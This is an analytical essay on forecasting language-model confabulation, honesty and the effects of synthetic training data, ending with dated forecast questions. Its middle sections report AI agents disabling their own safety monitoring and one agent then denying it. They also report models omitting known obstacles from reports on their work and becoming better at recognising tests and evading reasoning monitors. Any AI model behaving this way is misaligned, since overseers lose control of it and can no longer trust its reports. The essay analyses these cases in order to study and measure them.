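By late 2026, language models still confabulated, and training on AI text had not made them worse. In 2023 and 2024, some people had predicted that models would soon stop confabulating, and others had warned that such training would degrade them.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted on social media that confabulations would be "largely eliminated by 2025", according to Nieman Lab. *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will …* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar forecast in New Delhi the same month. Altman expected the problem to be in "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and thought people would no longer talk about it by then. In April 2024,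 a former Google researcher predicted that the problem would be solvable within a year, according to Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024).

All these deadlines had passed by the end of 2025, when most models still got more AA-Omniscience questions wrong than right. In September 2025, a report at the centre of a story about the Australian government came out in a new version with corrected citations. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) discussed the report in a post he filed under "hallucinations".

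The improvement Altman described did come, but later, and people still talk about the problem.

O'Brien also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who made the opposite forecast: "This isn't fixable." She has not been proved wrong, since every model still confabulates sometimes. Her claim that correct output is correct "by chance" looks much weaker now that a model can answer 79% of hard questions correctly. But she also expected the remaining failures to be in obscure cases, where readers are less likely to notice them, and that prediction has held up well.

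The warnings about AI text are harder to score because they rarely included a date or a test. Le cites papers from 2023 and 2024 which found that models trained on earlier models' output lose rare content first. Those results still hold for the training loops studied in the papers. The broader prediction, that models trained on the web would get worse as AI text spread, has not come true so far, at least for the facts that the usual tests cover.

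Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of general AI progress with 18 months of results and found that most were too low. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they say "six months", we should expect six to 18 months. The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although the result had not yet been formally validated. He adds that by October it had solved hundreds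 of other important open problems.

Forecasts for a single year were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on the mathematics test FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

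The forecasts that were too low mostly concern mathematics, programming and other work where a program can check the result, so developers can reward right answers directly. Obscure facts are harder to check, and the company leaders were too optimistic about them. The low forecasts therefore don't show that confabulation will also fall faster than people expect. If Todd's rule also applied to Altman's two-year forecast, the deadline would fall between June 2025 and June 2029.

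### Why accuracy does not forecast honesty

A new model can be more accurate but less honest than its predecessor. Suppose an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, completes 95 of 100 tasks and reports the other five as failures. Its successor completes 98 but reports success on all 100. Two of those reports are false, and a user who wants to find the two failures has to check all 100 tasks.

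OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models moved in this direction on some tests in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example and reports that extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, make such omissions much rarer. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, but knowing more facts about the world could not have prevented these omissions, because the model already knew about the obstacles.

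In a more serious case, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought the agents might have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation. The denial may have been a deliberate lie or a confabulation by an agent that had lost track of its actions, and a test of general knowledge would not detect either.

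Honesty is also harder to measure than accuracy. Recognising a test doesn't help a model recall a birthday it has never read, but a model that recognises a test can behave better in it than in ordinary use. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time. If so, honesty scores could rise even if models don't become more honest with their users.

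### Small amounts of bad training data

Bad training data can make a model less honest without lowering its test scores. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small open models on insecure program code, wrong mathematics and wrong medical advice. They then tested the models on MASK, a benchmark that uses a neutral question to establish what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. In one example, a model told customers that a product was healthy although it had information about an investigation into harmful substances.

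Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.9 for honesty on one part of MASK after training on correct mathematics, but 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. The scores were 55.1 after training on correct medical advice and 38.0 after training on wrong medical advice. Wrong mathematics did not lower honesty on another part of the test.

Hu and colleagues then mixed wrong medical answers into an ordinary set of instructions. When wrong answers made up 1% of the data (roughly 100 of 10,000 examples), Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by 25% relative to the original model, and Llama's fell by 8%. General ability did not fall even with larger amounts. Llama scored 70.2% on MMLU with 5% bad data and 69.8% with none, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the damage.

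A second test, which measures how often a model's final answer contradicts its reasoning and beliefs, gave less regular results. Llama's deception rate was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5% bad data, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Some of these differences are probably noise, so the 1% figure does not establish a general threshold.

The third experiment is closest to self-training. Llama played a therapist in chats with users simulated by another model. Some users were biased, meaning they wanted approval for harmful plans, such as a return to heavy drinking. The users in effect served as the verifier, because they rated the conversations and Llama trained on the highest-rated ones. Its deception rate was 27.9% when no users were biased, 30.5% when 10% were, and 36.5% when all were.

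Most of the bad data in these experiments was synthetic, but Hu and colleagues did not compare it with equally wrong text written by people, so their results suggest that wrong and harmful content is the problem, whoever wrote it. The evidence linking synthetic data to the behaviour of OpenAI's agents is even weaker. GPT-6 Astra was trained partly on text from earlier models, and experiments with small student models show that a model can pick up its teacher's traits even from correct answers, but nobody has shown that this caused the omissions or the false denial. Training that rewards apparent success is another possible cause.

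### When people ask a model instead of finding out

The accuracy of future models also depends on whether people keep writing down things they have found out for themselves. In Le's simple theory, a right answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding it subtracts c. People who find the answer themselves are always right, so they gain 1 − c. People who ask a model spend almost no effort and gain a on average, where a is the model's accuracy.

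If a is greater than 1 − c, asking pays better and more people do it. They then write down what the model told them, so the next model gets less fresh data and becomes less accurate. If a is less than 1 − c, people go back to finding out and accuracy recovers. The two effects balance at

a = 1 − c

With c = 0.3, accuracy settles at 70%, however large or well designed the model is. People end up no better off than before the model existed, because they gain 0.7 whether they ask the model or find the answer themselves.

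In this version, text written directly by models does not change the final accuracy, but it increases the number of people who have to find things out. Suppose 5% of facts change between one model and the next, and copying is otherwise perfect. The share of fresh data needed is then

0.05 × 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 12%

If people write all the text, 12% of them must find things out for themselves. If models write 60% of it, the same amount of fresh data has to come from the people who write the other 40%, so about 31% of them must find things out for themselves.

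When the cost of finding out differs between people, model-written text lowers accuracy. With costs spread evenly from 0 to 0.6, accuracy settles at 84% if models write none of the text and at 76% if they write 60% of it. In this case, people with high costs gain from having the model.

Cheap checking raises accuracy much more. Suppose people can check an answer for 0.05 and find out for themselves only if it is wrong. They gain 1 − 0.05 − 0.3(1 − a), which equals the gain from asking without checking when

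a = 1 − 0.05/0.7 ≈ 93%

Accuracy settles at 93% instead of 70%, because people who check answers write down correct facts, which the next model then learns. This happens only if a check costs less than c(1 − c), which is 0.21 here. Le concludes that tools for checking an answer against its source would protect future models as well as current users.

Le has tested this theory only in simulations built on the same assumptions, not with trained models or real users. The theory leaves out developers who buy data or have models search reliable sources, and people who would publish their findings anyway. It also applies only to facts that change or get lost in copying, because nobody has to rediscover a fact that never changes and that every model copies perfectly.

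### Building a forecast

Accuracy may rise on some kinds of questions and fall on others, so it is better to forecast each kind separately than to make one overall forecast. Questions can be grouped by whether the answer can be checked, how often people write about the fact, and how fast the fact changes. The table gives the expected direction of change for answers from memory, without search.

| Type of question | Expected accuracy | Main reason |
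|---|---|---|
| A program can check the answer | Rising quickly | Developers can generate and reward as many correct solutions as they need |
| Often written about, stable | Rising slowly from a high level | The fact survives copying and appears in many wordings |
| Rarely written about, stable | Rising if developers rewrite the source, otherwise flat or falling | Larger models store more, but copying loses rare facts first |
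| Often written about, changing | Falling after each training cut-off, then recovering with the next model | New statements soon become common |
| Rarely written about, changing | Low, with little improvement | Few new statements exist to correct the old ones |
| No agreed answer | Not measurable as accuracy | A verifier can check only whether a judge agrees |

The last row still allows a forecast of honesty, such as whether the model will present a disputed opinion as settled.

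Search should help most with facts that change over time, but only if someone has published the new value and the model finds it. A forecast therefore has to state whether the model is allowed to search.

New facts and changed facts also cause different errors. In one of Le's experiments, the human text gradually moved on to new passages. With 30% fresh data, the training text kept 81% of the rarer words found in fully fresh text when the passages stayed the same, and 70% when they changed completely in every generation. The training text was missing new words, but nothing the models had copied became false. A model can learn to decline a question about an event it has never read about. An outdated address is more dangerous, because the model may have learned it well and have no sign that it has changed.

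A service's overall accuracy can rise even as its accuracy on rare facts falls. Suppose 80% of its questions concern calculations and common facts, and 20% concern rare facts. If accuracy rises from 88% to 95% on the first group and falls from 40% to 35% on the second, overall accuracy rises from 78% to 83%. A correct forecast of overall accuracy could therefore mislead a local historian who asks mostly about rare facts.

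Forecasts of honesty need a similar split. Abstention and calibration should improve where developers reward them, but the rate of guessing has risen between some recent releases and fallen between others. It is least certain whether agents' reports about their own work will become more honest. Developers can reduce a known type of omission, as the Codex instructions show, but longer tasks give agents more to misreport and leave users with more to check.

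### Indicators and questions with a date

Forecasters should track both accuracy and the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Tests should report results separately for rare facts and recently changed facts, and count outdated answers separately from invented ones. The share of AI text on the least linked websites is more informative about the supply of fresh data than the average share across the whole web.

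Successive system cards are the most useful public record for forecasting honesty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers confabulation separately from deceptive interactions with users, and includes a test with a broken search tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) adds a section on "blocker deception", which also appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The two earlier documents also report performance on cases users had flagged, which may be closer to everyday use than a fixed set of questions.

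A forecast can be scored only if its terms are clear. *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, a question on a play-money prediction market, did not define "fixed" and left the decision to the person who asked it. Traders put the chance at 8% in November 2025. These four questions are easier to settle:

1. By 31 December 2027, will a model answer at least 85% of AA-Omniscience version 1.1 correctly and at most 5% incorrectly? This is more likely than not. Fable 5.2 is 6 points short of the first target and Gemini 4 Carbon already meets the second, but no model comes close to both.
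2. Will OpenAI's next flagship model after GPT-6.2 Astra omit fewer obstacles on the same tests, according to a system card published by 31 December 2027? This is likely, because developers tend to fix weaknesses they have publicised. If OpenAI changes the tests, the question should be cancelled.
3. Will a repeat of the Common Crawl study by Visokay and colleagues, with the same method, find AI text on at least 30% of pages in August 2027? This is somewhat likely. The share was about 24% in August 2026 and had been rising by 8.1 points a year, which would bring it to about 32%.
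4. By 31 December 2027, will a developer publish a comparison of two models with at least 30 billion parameters that differ only in their share of synthetic data, with results for rare facts? This is unlikely, because such a comparison is expensive and most leading developers do not publish even the synthetic share of their training data.
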